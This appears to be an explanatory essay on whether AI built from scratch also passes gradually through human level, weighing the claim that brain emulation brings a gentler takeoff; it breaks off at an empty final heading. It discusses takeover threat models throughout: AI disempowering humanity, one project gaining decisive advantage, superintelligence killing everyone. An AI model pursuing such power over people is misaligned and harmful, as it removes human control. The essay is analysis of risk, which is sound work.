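# Whether AI Built from Scratch Also Passes Gradually Through Human Level, and What That Means for Brain Emulation's Claimed Gentler Takeoff

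## Brain emulation, AI built from scratch, and what a gradual passage means

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technology for copying a particular brain into a computer. The copy would be a model detailed enough to think and behave as that brain does. Nobody has emulated a human brain, or even a mouse brain. The main alternative route to human-level machine intelligence is de novo AI, which engineers design or train from scratch, without copying a brain. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, are the leading current example.

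Some people who worry about the dangers of advanced AI have argued that brain emulation would be safer, partly because it would leave more time to react. An emulation of an ordinary adult would start at about human level, they say, while AI built from scratch might jump from clearly below people to far above them, leaving no time to notice a problem and respond. When this argument first circulated, no AI was near enough to human level to test it. Language models have since improved through a long series of versions. Whether that undermines the case for emulation depends a good deal on what "gradual" means, and writers have used the word in at least four senses.

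### Copying a brain and training a model

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a technical roadmap that grew out of an Oxford workshop, divides the emulation of a brain into three parts, the first of which is scanning. A laboratory preserves a brain chemically, cuts it into very thin slices and images every slice in enough detail to show the synapses, the junctions through which neurons signal to one another. The workshop's consensus was that a scan would have to resolve details of about 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres.

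The next step is translation, in which software aligns the images, traces each neuron through thousands of slices, and identifies the types of cell and synapse. It also has to estimate quantities that the images do not directly show, such as how strong a connection is or how readily a cell fires. Finally, a computer with enough memory and speed runs the resulting model, along with a simulated body and surroundings that provide its sensory input and carry out its movements.

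The plan assumes that engineers can do all this without understanding how a brain produces intelligence. They would need an inventory of its parts and the rules for how each part changes from moment to moment. This works only if there is some level of detail below which a rough summary is enough, so that nobody has to model every molecule. Most workshop participants guessed that this level lies somewhere between networks of firing neurons and the chemistry inside cells. Sandberg and Bostrom conceded that emulation is infeasible if no such level exists.

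They also distinguished simulation, which reproduces what a system does, from emulation, which reproduces the internal causes of what it does. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model could imitate the diarist's style and opinions very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would most likely make one up. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it was missing. Likewise, a language model trained on the writing of millions of people is not an emulation of any of them.

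So far the three steps work, in part, on small animals. HHMI Janelia, Google and their partners have mapped the brain and central nervous system of a male fruit fly (Januszewski and Jain, 2026, *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map is advancing neuroscience*). The largest piece of human brain imaged at the level of synapses is about one cubic millimetre, and Zanichelli and colleagues report that people had fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons. Mapping costs have fallen from an estimated $16,500 per neuron for the first roundworm map to about $100 in recent work on larval zebrafish. A wiring map does not determine many of the quantities a model needs. Recordings of living brains would settle them, but no recording yet covers 90% of any animal's neurons at once.

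People can also easily mistake a failed emulation for a successful one. In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, announced that it had "uploaded" a fruit fly and released a video of the brain model steering a virtual fly's body. Two weeks later, according to The Transmitter's *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models*, a preprint showed that a network based on a roundworm's wiring could also drive a digital fly's body. Lifelike movement is therefore weak evidence that a model reproduces the brain it came from. Carboncopies responded by calling for agreed definitions and success criteria for each goal in brain emulation.

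A language model is made quite differently. The developer starts with a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, or parameters, initially set at random. In the first phase of training, the network receives stretches of human writing and assigns a probability to every possible next word or fragment of a word. A training program then adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the fragment that actually came next. Mathematically, the program lowers the average of −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to the correct fragment. After trillions of these corrections, the network has learned grammar, many facts and some ability to reason, because all of these help predict what people write.

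In a later phase, called reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems whose answers a computer can check, such as a mathematics question with a known solution or code that must pass a set of tests. The training program makes the choices that led to successful attempts more likely. Developers also train on human judgments of which answers are better. The checkable tasks matter more for the present question because a checker can reward a solution that no person would have found. Training on them therefore leaves the model less tied to what humans have written than training only to predict text.

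The model does not become "human-level" at a single moment in either phase. Its abilities build up during training and from one model to the next, at different rates for different tasks. An emulation would instead acquire a brain's abilities together, to the extent that the copy worked.

### How writers have defined the speed of takeoff

Much of the debate's vocabulary comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom graphed the ability of the most capable machine over time. A horizontal line marks the human baseline, which is the intellectual ability of a representative adult with the information sources and technical aids of a developed country. He fixed this line at its 2014 level, so it doesn't rise if people become more capable. The combined ability of humanity is higher on the graph, and strong superintelligence is far above that. Takeoff is the climb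 from the human baseline to strong superintelligence. A person can have a firm view on how fast takeoff will be without knowing when it will start.

Bostrom classified takeoffs by how long they last. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, leaving time to negotiate treaties, train experts and try one remedy after another. A moderate takeoff lasts months or years, so existing institutions could react but would have little time to build new ones. A fast takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days, and people could do little beyond what they had prepared beforehand. Bostrom thought a slow takeoff was improbable, though he did not rule it out.

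His reasoning started from a simple relation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the design effort going into the system, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is how much effort a given improvement takes. Nobody has a unit for either, and Bostrom presented the relation as qualitative. It separates two reasons progress might speed up: people or machines put in more effort, or each improvement takes less effort.

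In Bostrom's example, outside researchers apply a constant effort c to improving a system of intelligence I, and recalcitrance falls as 1/I. Then dI/dt = cI, which is steady exponential growth, and Bostrom set the doubling time at 18 months. If the system also works on its own improvement, adding effort in proportion to its intelligence, then dI/dt = (c + I)I. From the point where the system contributes as much as everyone outside it, the next doubling takes 7.5 months, and the system becomes a thousand times more capable in just under 18 months. The numbers are only illustrative, but the takeoff is explosive even though the system passes through every level of intelligence on the way up.

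Bostrom's endpoints have proved hard to define. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, calls both "AGI" (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do any intellectual work people can) and "superintelligence" very slippery terms. She prefers to ask how many years of progress in physical technology, at the old human pace, each calendar year would bring once AI could do all of scientists' intellectual work. In the fast view she describes, centuries of progress arrive within months or even days of the first godlike AI. In the "slow" view, the world still becomes unrecognizable in a matter of years.

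Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, had already defined takeoff speed by economic growth in *Takeoff speeds* (2018), and *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* reproduces his definition beside Bostrom's. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. It is fast if the one-year doubling comes without an earlier four-year doubling. If world output never doubles within a year, there is no takeoff in this sense. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year. World output now grows by about 3% a year and takes more than two decades to double, so even Christiano's slow takeoff would be a sharp acceleration.

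The two definitions can classify the same events differently, because Bostrom's is about what a machine can do and Christiano's is about what happens to the economy. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* points out that AI could develop slowly but still have little effect on output until it was nearly transformative. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose AI accounts for 1% of the world economy and grows fivefold every year, while everything else grows by 3%. The first one-year doubling of total output begins a little over two years later. Output has risen by only about half in the four years before that point, so Christiano's test classifies this as a fast takeoff, even though the AI sector grew at a constant rate.

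Tom Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* proposes a measure tied more closely to ability. It defines takeoff as the passage from AI that could readily do 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks, weighted by their value, to AI that could readily do all of them. Davidson distinguishes this takeoff in capabilities from the takeoff in impact, which also depends on how quickly people put AI to work. Writing before the recent run of progress, he gave a probability of about 15% that the takeoff in capabilities would take less than a year even if progress was continuous, and about 60% that it would take less than five.

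### Four things "gradual" can mean

A reader may take "gradual" AI progress to mean only that AI reached each level in order, without skipping any. In this sense, if AI is now better than the best human at some task, it was once about as good as an average one.

People also use the word for small steps between successive systems. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* quotes the researcher Katja Grace, who measures the size of a step by how many years of progress at the earlier rate would have produced the same improvement. A system that brings two decades of progress at once is a large discontinuity. If a new system is roughly on trend, there is no discontinuity, even if the trend is steep.

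"Continuity" here means that progress comes in small steps and skips no levels. These usually go together, but not always. A laboratory might train one model for three weeks, during which it goes from a weak beginner to better than any expert, and release only the finished product. The model passed through every human level during training, but the whole human range lies between it and the last system anyone could use. And if the range from a weak human to the best is very narrow on some broader scale of ability, as some theorists have thought, a step that looks modest against the long-run trend could take a new system past the whole range.

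A third meaning is that the passage takes a long time. We can measure this by the crossing time, the calendar time AI takes to go from weak human performance at a given skill to better than the best humans. Even a continuous passage can have an arbitrarily short crossing time. The crossing time covers the period in which people can still compare a machine with themselves. Bostrom's takeoff covers a somewhat different period, which starts at a representative adult and runs far past the best expert.

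Suppose ability at a skill doubles every T months and the human range spans six doublings, a factor of 64. Crossing the range then takes 6T months. If ability means the length of task a system can finish, a factor of 64 would be the difference between a job that takes a person fifteen minutes and one that takes sixteen hours. The values below are illustrative, not measurements of the human range. For the last column, suppose a government starts work on a response when AI enters the range and needs 24 months to finish it.

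| Doubling time (T) | Crossing time (6T) | Doublings while the 24-month response is under way |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 42 months | 3.4 |
| 3.6 months | about 22 months | 6.7 |
| 1 month | 6 months | 24 |

All three paths are continuous. They are the same curve with the time axis compressed by different amounts, so a developer who released a new model at every doubling would release the same series of models on each. People have years to respond only if the doubling time is seven months. In that case, the government's measure comes into force when AI is a little over halfway across the human range, 18 months before it passes the best humans. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the measure comes into force just after AI has passed the best humans, and with a doubling time of one month, it comes into force 18 months after.

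The doubling time may also change. If the first doubling takes seven months and each later one takes three quarters as long as the one before, the crossing takes 23 months. A projection based only on the first doubling would give 42 months.

For this reason, several writers object to "slow takeoff" as a name for a smooth one. *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* tentatively predicts that a smooth takeoff would take less calendar time, on average, than an abrupt one. Davidson's model includes a plausible mechanism for this, in which partly capable AI helps with AI research and so shortens the time from 20% to 100% of tasks by a factor of about 2.5. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* illustrates the general point with the face of Mount Everest, which is gradual and continuous but dangerous to ski down.

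The fourth meaning is warning that people outside the project can see. A long crossing does not guarantee this, because a company could spend the full 42 months of the slowest path improving a model that it never releases or describes. Bostrom thought a takeoff lasting decades would inevitably become news, but one lasting months or years might stay within a small group. Some of the most useful evidence is already internal to the laboratories. In the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) regard the degree to which AI is speeding up AI research as the leading indicator most relevant to rapid gains. They argue that the laboratories are best placed to track it, and that outsiders inferring it from indirect signals would be far less reliable.

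Openness alone may not be enough, because observers also have to know what to watch. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* recounts an objection from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing proponent of sudden takeoff, that progress may look smooth only in hindsight, once somebody has found the right quantity to graph. Economic statistics could easily be the wrong quantity. Davidson estimated a roughly 15% chance that AI would be adding less than $3 trillion a year to the world economy when systems able to disempower humanity first existed.

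People can also have warning of a human-level mind without gradual progress through lower levels. A public project might spend ten years building scanning machines and then switch on a human-level mind without having built a weaker one first. If it had published its progress every month, hardly anybody would be surprised.

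## The argument that emulation would bring a gentler takeoff

The argument can be set out in four steps:

1. An emulation begins at human level.
2. De novo AI may pass from below human level to far above it without stopping.
3. It is safer for machine intelligence to stay near human level for a while, because people can then notice problems and respond.
4. So emulation is the gentler route and, in that respect, the safer one.

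The conclusion doesn't yet follow. The first step places emulation at the human baseline to begin with, but nothing in the argument shows that it would stay there. A company that ran one emulation in January might run a million by March. Or it might run the same one a thousand times faster, so that it did almost three years of thinking every day. The argument needs the further claim that emulations would move past the human baseline more slowly than AI would.

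Writers have offered four reasons to expect a gentler takeoff from emulation, or something close to it. Emulations would become faster and more numerous before they became better at thinking. Each would need so much computing power that few could run at first. They could not merge into one giant mind, as an AI might. And people would see emulation coming, whereas AI might result from an unexpected insight. Evidence that AI progresses gradually weakens some of these reasons much more than others.

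Bostrom discussed all four in *Superintelligence*, but he did not endorse the conclusion. He listed a slower takeoff as the last of three "putative" advantages of emulation, after a better understanding of what the machine can do and the inheritance of human motives. He wrote that it is "not clear" why emulation should lead to a slower takeoff than AI, then suggested two possible reasons, computing power and the giant mind, each with a "perhaps".

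### More minds of a familiar kind

The owner of an emulation could make it faster by running it on better computers, or get more work done by running copies. Making it think *better* would mean altering a brain model that nobody designed. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with Carl Shulman, Anna Salamon compared the brain to "spaghetti code", software so tangled that a change in one place has unpredictable effects elsewhere.

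Emulation appeals partly because emulations would have abilities in the human range, while AI built from scratch might skip that range. This reason holds only if AI does skip it. If AI also spends time in the human range, people can study near-human AI too.

The other part of the argument is that the first gains would be of a familiar kind, which could be true however AI develops. Bostrom found it plausible that people would understand an emulation's strengths and weaknesses better than an AI's, since they have long experience of human minds. But he thought this applied to an unmodified copy. Nobody has experience of how a human mind responds to changes meant to make it more intelligent, and an AI built by careful engineers might be more predictable in that respect.

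Human-like minds could still change the world very fast. The economist Robin Hanson, who expects emulation to be the route to advanced machine intelligence, extrapolated from two earlier accelerations in economic growth, the agricultural and industrial revolutions. In the passage that Econlib (2008) quotes, a third acceleration on the same pattern would take the world economy from doubling every 15 years or so to doubling every week to month. If the change were as gradual as the Industrial Revolution, output would be doubling every year within three years of the first noticeable departure from trend. Two years after that, it might have grown a million-fold. Two past cases are little evidence to base a forecast on, but the extrapolation does not depend on any individual mind being smarter than a human.

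Bostrom also gave reasons to expect recalcitrance, the effort each improvement takes, to fall sharply just after the first emulation works, so that emulations would improve fastest at human level, where they start. Scanning and translation are the hard part, and improving the emulation afterwards is mostly a software problem. Programmers could add neurons to one region to see what happens, or look for simpler neuron models that do the same job. The company could scan more talented people. Its managers could copy, pause and reset workers, and would presumably find many new ways to organize work. Recalcitrance would rise again once people had made the easy improvements, but by then the takeoff might be well under way.

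### How many could run at once

A hardware overhang exists when the software first works and there is already enough computing power to run many copies of it, or to run copies very fast. Suppose a project can obtain computing power C, and one mind running at human speed needs c. The project can then run about C/c minds at human speed, or fewer minds faster, to the extent that the program can use extra processors. If C/c is large, the project has a whole workforce as soon as the software works.

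Sandberg (2010), in *Why early singularities are softer*, an account of a talk he gave with Shulman, argued that the sharpness of a takeoff depends on whether hardware or software is the last obstacle. If it is hardware, the first human-level machine will use nearly all the computing power its makers can afford, and further growth has to wait for better or more plentiful chips. If it is software, chips keep improving while researchers look for the missing idea. By the time they find it, hardware is much better than they need, and the takeoff can be sharp.

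Emulation might have the smaller overhang because it is wasteful. It reproduces the brain's machinery in detail, including much that may contribute little to thought, so c is large. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a 2026 memo, estimates that one emulation would need the equivalent of 10,000 to 40,000 H100s, a type of Nvidia chip common in AI data centres. The main constraint is memory, since the state of the synapses alone would fill 3 to 5 petabytes. The memo projects a world stock of about 40 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026. That stock could run 2,000 emulations at 20,000 H100s each, or 2.5 to 5 million copies of a leading language model at 8 to 16 each.

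The memo also estimates that an emulation would be limited to roughly five times human speed, because the chips running it would have to synchronize after every tenth of a millisecond of simulated time.

This reason for expecting a gentler takeoff does not depend on a sudden leap in AI, because a model produced by many small improvements is as easy to copy as one produced by a breakthrough. Gradual progress does narrow the gap somewhat, though. If slightly weaker models already occupy most of the world's chips when a human-level model appears, the new model largely takes over their work, so total machine labour rises less than if those chips had been doing something else. Bostrom expected a similar effect on costs, with hardware becoming more expensive as digital minds used more of it.

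A more serious difficulty is that the figure of 2,000 emulations is for 2026, when nobody can build one. If the stock of computing power doubled ten times before the first emulation worked, there would be enough for about two million. Sandberg pointed out in 2010 that emulation also has a hardware overhang if neuroscience turns out to be the last obstacle. Eckersley and Sandberg concluded in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (2014) that emulation would probably be safer if it came sooner, because slower processors would make its effects more gradual. Bostrom suggested that anyone who wanted to promote emulation could fund scanning, which would make computing power more likely to be the final bottleneck and so tend to slow the takeoff.

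The waste might not last, either. After the most promising savings, the memo's emulation still performs between 3 × 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁸ operations a second. The memo cites Joseph Carlsmith's central estimate that 10¹⁵ would be enough for the brain's cognitive work. If engineers could remove the difference, and memory needs fell in proportion, the same chips would run 300 to 1,000 times as many emulations. The memo expresses doubt that this would work for behaviour over months or years, and does not estimate how far the reduction could go. This is still a real weakness in the argument, because an inefficient first emulation leaves room for a very large improvement without new hardware. Bostrom thought such savings would be especially easy to find if chips had been plentiful during development.

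### One giant mind or many ordinary ones

Bostrom also suggested that an AI could perhaps more easily absorb all the available computing power into "one giant integrated intellect". Emulations would surpass humanity only in speed and number. A million copies of a competent physicist could check a million calculations, but there may be ideas that none of them could have.

Gradual progress in AI does not undermine this reason, which concerns what happens above human level. An AI could pass slowly through every level of human ability and then develop kinds of thought that no person or emulation could follow. If so, AI would reach strong superintelligence by a path unavailable to unmodified emulations.

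The limit on quality applies only to unmodified emulations, so it would hold only until someone looked for a useful edit and found one. Salamon pointed out that evolution improved brains by trying variations, and that people running emulations could do the same, then copy any variation that worked to every machine at once. She also warned that edited brains could soon become inhuman.

Many separate minds could also act as one agent. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) argued that evolutionary pressures would favour groups of related emulations whose members were ready to sacrifice themselves for the group. Such a group could avoid most of the effort that ordinary firms and armies put into getting people with different aims to cooperate. Shulman thought that these groups might increase the danger of human values being overridden, though they might also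 help to solve global coordination problems. A superorganism would not think as deeply as a single giant intellect, but it might make events nearly as hard to control.

### Seeing it coming

Bostrom expected more warning before emulation than before AI, because emulation requires so much laborious preparatory work, while an unexpected conceptual breakthrough could always bring AI sooner. In 2014 he was confident that emulation was at least fifteen or twenty years away. Sarma and colleagues add that emulation's milestones, such as scanning resolution and simulation speed, are easier to measure than progress in AI, where benchmark scores are often ambiguous.

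Bostrom treated advance notice and takeoff speed as separate considerations, but *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) conflates them. It credits him with the view that emulation would have a slower takeoff, but the reason it gives is that people could forecast emulation from the massive investment in scanning hardware. A good forecast gives people time before the first emulation runs, but it doesn't slow down what happens afterwards. The paper also says that takeoff could be faster than expected if early, coarse simulations helped to build better ones. The career-advice organization 80,000 Hours seems to sort these considerations better in its profile of brain emulation, which adapts Bostrom's list, including predictable arrival but leaving out slower takeoff.

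Gradual AI progress would weaken this reason the most of the four, because the comparison depends on AI arriving by surprise. If AI instead improves through a series of public systems, those systems also give people warning, and arguably better warning. A scanner with twice the resolution shows that emulation is nearer but reveals little about how a digital mind would behave, whereas people can test a working AI slightly weaker than the next one. Emulation may keep the advantage Sarma and colleagues describe, that engineers can say more exactly how far they still have to go.

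Katja Grace went further in *Superintelligence 27*, her 2015 notes for an online reading group on Bostrom's book. She wrote that it seems unclear that an emulation transition would be slower than an AI transition, and that there is an unusual reason to expect abrupt progress with emulation. She argued in *Discontinuous paths* that most technologies improve smoothly because people design them bit by bit, whereas emulation would copy a finished design from nature. She compared this to an advanced civilization keeping its nanotechnology in a locked building nearby. People could get better at picking locks for years without gaining any nanotechnology, then gain all of it on the day they got in.

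Grace's point is about how emulation arrives and leaves open how quickly emulations would improve afterwards. But it makes the first step of the argument less reassuring, because beginning at human level may be just the sort of jump that worried people about AI.

### Whether slower is safer

The remaining premise is that time spent near human level makes the transition safer. The case for it is fairly strong. People can correct mistakes during the transition as well as before it. In Bostrom's account, a smaller hardware overhang has two further benefits. If a dangerous system needs a great deal of hardware to become powerful, people can more easily contain it by denying it hardware. Large projects also keep their advantage over small ones, which is good if the large ones are more careful.

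Bostrom's main worry about a slow takeoff was that it would leave many competing powers. If takeoff lasts days, the first project will almost certainly finish before the next one starts, but if it lasts many years, several projects will probably be going through it together, with none far enough ahead to dominate. Bostrom called the desirability of that outcome "very doubtful". Rivals in a race have a reason to skimp on safety. Salamon described a further danger, that a long period of competition between digital minds could wear away human values if employers could engineer job skills without the traits that normally accompany them. Bostrom saw a compensating benefit in a fast takeoff, which would make a single world decision-maker more likely. He thought this might justify some extra risk during the transition if later coordination failures were the greater threat.

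How much this worry counts against a slow takeoff depends partly on whether slowness prevents one project from winning outright. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued from historical analogies that one project could still win outright, but described this as at best one argument among many. In any case, a slow takeoff of AI built from scratch would also give people more time and leave more rivals in the race, so neither effect favours emulation.

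### The risk of a second transition

Even after a perfectly gentle emulation takeoff, people could still build de novo AI. Bostrom expected mature AI to be more powerful than emulation and to make it obsolete for most purposes. A world that gets emulation first therefore faces two dangerous transitions, instead of the one it might have faced if AI had come first.

Let p₁ be the probability of catastrophe in the emulation transition, and p₂ the probability of catastrophe in the later AI transition if the world survives the first. The total risk is then

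p₁ + (1 − p₁)p₂

Let q be the risk if AI comes first. Emulation first is safer only if the total is below q, which requires

p₂ < (q − p₁) / (1 − p₁)

Suppose, for illustration, that q is 20% and p₁ is 5%. Then the detour reduces total risk only if p₂ is below about 16%, which means that having emulations must cut the danger of the AI transition by at least a fifth. A gentler emulation takeoff lowers p₁, but even if p₁ fell to zero, the detour would gain nothing unless p₂ was lower than q.

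Bostrom thought p₂ would probably be lower. Emulations running fast and in large numbers would be closer to the AI in ability than biological people are, which might help them control it. He gave this little weight because the gap could still be wide. He gave more attention to lead time. If the first project to build emulations was six months ahead of its rivals and ran them at 100,000 times human speed, the emulations could work on AI safety for 50,000 subjective years before anyone caught up.

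Salamon and Shulman based their case for emulation on this sort of consideration, not on a gentle takeoff. Salamon said that emulation "is not a stable state", since emulated researchers could design AI faster than human ones can. She still thought emulation probably improved humanity's chances. Emulations would be relatively familiar and would start with human values, so people could work out many safeguards before the technology existed. An operator could test an emulation in a role, restart it from a saved copy and test it again, although moral objections might rule this out. Emulations might also coordinate more easily and, being potentially immortal, take a longer view. If emulations ran a thousand times faster than people, a developer with a four-year lead would have four thousand years of thinking time. Four years is Salamon's figure for the American lead in building the atomic bomb.

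None of this requires AI to leap past human level, but it conflicts with the hardware argument for a gentler takeoff. The hardware argument depends on computing power being scarce when emulation arrives, while the lead-time argument depends on it being abundant. At the memo's limit of five times human speed, Salamon's four years become twenty for the emulations, and Bostrom's six months become two and a half years. Extra copies could make up some of the difference, but scarce hardware would limit those too. An advocate of emulation can't reasonably claim in full both a slow transition and thousands of years of preparation for the next one.

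Emulation would also have to come first, which Salamon was least sure about. Better hardware, brain imaging and computational neuroscience would all speed up brain-like AI too. Bostrom feared that a push for emulation would instead produce neuromorphic AI, which borrows some of the brain's methods without copying any particular person and would not have human motives by default. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* similarly argues that researchers must partly understand the brain before they can emulate it, and that if this partial understanding is powerful, AI developers are likely to use it first.

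Bostrom judged that, overall, emulation would probably make the AI transition less risky, but that it was "very unclear" how the combined risk of an emulation transition and a later AI transition compared with the risk of going straight to AI. He thought the emulation-first path should appeal only to someone quite pessimistic about humanity's ability to manage the AI transition without it.

Gradual AI progress makes this harder for emulation in a way the four reasons don't cover. If time near human level makes a transition safer, then learning that AI will also spend time there should lower q. Suppose q falls from 20% to 10% while p₁ stays at 5%. The risk of the AI transition in a world with emulations would then have to be below about 5%, where before it could be as high as 16%. The same discovery might also lower p₂, since the later AI would presumably be gradual too, but p₁ would remain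 as an added risk.

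## Why AI was expected to jump past human level, and the case against

Bostrom thought a takeoff, if one came, would probably be explosive, but he did not claim to know that AI would skip human level. He described several circumstances in which a little more work would take a system from below human level to far above it. Yudkowsky was more confident, and much of the later debate has been over his view.

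### A missing insight or a hidden subsystem

In the simplest case, researchers have everything they need for human-level AI except one idea, which takes them years to find. Sandberg's point about software bottlenecks applies here, since computers would keep improving in the meantime. Bostrom thought that once somebody had the idea, AI might go from below human level to radically above it without passing through the levels in between.

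AI Impacts, Grace's research group, answered this and several related arguments in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*. If intelligence does rest on one simple idea and researchers already have it, they probably just need to accumulate enough computing power, which people would ordinarily expect to produce continuous progress. If they don't have it, a jump is likely only if intelligence is unusually simple for an invention and simple inventions tend to cause jumps. People have invented many simple things, but large jumps are rare. AI Impacts found the argument weak but said that good evidence for both conditions would make it compelling.

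The idea of a missing piece has persisted since language models arrived. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that artificial superintelligence would kill everyone. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, in the book's online supplement, suggests that poor long-term memory and an inability to keep learning may be holding AI back, and that something could "click" once developers fix these problems.

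Bostrom's other case involves an AI with two parts, one made up of specialized problem-solving methods and the other capable of general reasoning. The system uses whichever gives the better answer. If the specialized part performs at level S and the general part at level G(t), which rises over time, overall performance is

P(t) = max(S, G(t))

Suppose S is 40 points and G starts at zero and gains 5 points a month. Overall performance stays at 40 for eight months, then begins to climb by 5 points a month, although nobody is working harder. People watching only overall performance would conclude that the project had stalled and then suddenly taken off.

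The system in this example still passes through every level, including 41 and 42, on its way to 60, and only its rate of improvement changes abruptly. Anyone who tested the general part separately would have seen it improving from the first month. So the main danger of a hidden subsystem is that people get less warning, and better measurement can deal with that. A hidden subsystem also seems less likely with language models than with the system Bostrom imagined, because their developers sell the general-purpose part directly and test it constantly.

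### How wide is the human range?

Yudkowsky argued that people misjudge AI's progress because they put a "village idiot" and Einstein at opposite ends of the scale of intelligence. He proposed a scale, which Bostrom reproduced, that puts the two at almost the same point, far above a mouse and a chimpanzee. An AI could improve steadily past the animals while people still called it dumb, then go from the village idiot's level to Einstein's in about a month. Bostrom added that AI would almost certainly take longer to reach the village idiot's level than to go from there to far beyond any human.

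The usual argument that AI will jump past human level is that human brains are all so alike. AI Impacts' *Making or breaking a thinking machine* rejects the inference that if imperceptible differences in design separate the least intelligent person from the most intelligent, the range of human intelligence must be very narrow and AI development will cross it very quickly.

But small differences can matter a lot when they are faults. Breaking a random part of a machine often makes it work worse, but this doesn't mean the machine was easy to design, or that adding a random part would improve it. Human differences may be partly of this kind. Every generation acquires new harmful mutations, and natural selection takes time to remove them, so people would vary in ability even if it were extremely hard to improve on the best human brain. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* therefore concludes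 that this variation provides very little evidence about how quickly AI will improve.

The same page gives some evidence that human performance varies widely. The top researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive. In one year of the Putnam, a university mathematics competition, a third of the entrants scored zero and at least one scored 100. But these figures measure output, and a tenfold difference in output might still correspond to a small difference in design.

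The time machines have taken to cross the range of human performance is more informative. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (AI Impacts, 2020) uses Elo ratings, which estimate playing strength from results. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) does the same for Go, and *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (AI Impacts, 2020) covers a test in which a program gets five guesses at what a photograph shows.

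| Task | AI enters the human range | AI passes the top of the range | Crossing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957, at beginner level | 2006, above the highest human rating | about 49 years |
| Go | before 1987, at beginner level | 2017 | more than 30 years |
| Image recognition | 2012, above untrained people | 2015, above a trained person | 3 years |

Some of these endpoints are uncertain. The 1957 chess figure comes from a graph whose sources AI Impacts could not find, and the early Go ratings are informed guesses. The "untrained people" in the image recognition comparison were five AI Impacts staff and friends, whose median accuracy was 81%. The top of that range is a single trained annotator who made errors on 5.1% of images. Nobody competes seriously at classifying photographs, so the best possible human performance may be much higher, in which case the true time to cross the human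 range would be longer.

Long-term averages can also hide short bursts of progress. *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) compares Grace's long-term view of game-playing programs with the final stretch in Go, where programs went in six months from never having beaten a professional in a fair game to beating a many-time world champion. Those six months may matter more than the previous thirty years to someone who cares mostly about expert ability.

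Still, all three crossings took much longer than a month. Yudkowsky may be right that the human range is tiny compared with the space of possible minds, but the time AI takes to cross it also depends on how fast AI improves. He has since conceded that he underestimated how long that would take. AI Impacts cautions that most of its examples are board games, and that past crossing times would be a poor guide if AI began improving itself. Minds also may not fit on a single scale. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) argues that general intelligence is the ability to achieve many kinds of goals in many environments, which no single scale can capture without arbitrary choices.

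### Chimpanzees, humans and thresholds

Yudkowsky and Soares now put more weight on thresholds than on the width of the human range. A smooth change in a cause can have an abrupt effect, which they illustrate with nuclear fission. If each neutron in a lump of uranium leads on average to k more, then N neutrons become Nkⁿ after n generations. When k is 0.99, a million neutrons dwindle to about 43 after a thousand generations. Adding a little uranium can raise k to 1.01 without changing the physics, and a million neutrons then become about 21 billion over the same number of generations.

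The evidence that intelligence has such a threshold comes from comparing chimpanzees and humans. Human brains are three or four times larger and wired somewhat differently, but *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?* points out that they contain no special engineering module to explain why only humans have gone to the Moon. Our ancestors' brains grew gradually, yet an enormous gap between the two species' abilities opened up quickly on an evolutionary timescale.

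Nobody knows what the critical change was, and Yudkowsky and Soares say that this leaves AI developers "flying blind". They note that a three- or fourfold increase is small for AI. OpenAI's GPT-2 language model had about 1.5 billion parameters, and GPT-4 has about 1.8 trillion by an unofficial estimate, a thousandfold increase in four years. That is about five quadruplings, and none of them opened a gap like the one between chimpanzees and people. This is some evidence that a threshold isn't easy to hit, though it can't show that the next quadrupling is safe.

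Christiano replies that evolution did not optimize for engineering ability. *MIRI conversations technology forecasting and gradualism* summarizes his view as giving the chimpanzee argument some weight but faulting it for ignoring optimization for performance. Evolution selected apes for survival and reproduction, so there was no pressure to produce an animal with a tenth of human engineering ability on the way to humans. AI developers choose the designs that do useful work at every stage, so they should build a mediocre AI engineer before a good one.

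AI Impacts makes two further objections. Humans may owe much of their success to language, which lets groups share innovations, and less to being individually far more capable than apes. And if larger systems bring such disproportionate gains, developers should already be using as much hardware as they can afford, so there would be no unused hardware to produce a sudden leap.

Yudkowsky thinks this misses what the example shows. Whatever evolution was selecting for, adding fairly few genes turned an ape into something that could build nuclear reactors. He infers that there must be designs for which a small change brings very broad abilities, and that AI research might come across one too. This seems right, but it shows that such a leap is possible and gives little evidence of how likely it is when people search differently from evolution. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* criticizes Christiano's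 reply at length, yet its author ended up only slightly more inclined to expect a very fast takeoff.

Yudkowsky and Soares themselves acknowledge a further weakness. Language, and later science and industry, may have been the thresholds that mattered for humans, but present-day AI had some knowledge of all three from the start.

### The unread library

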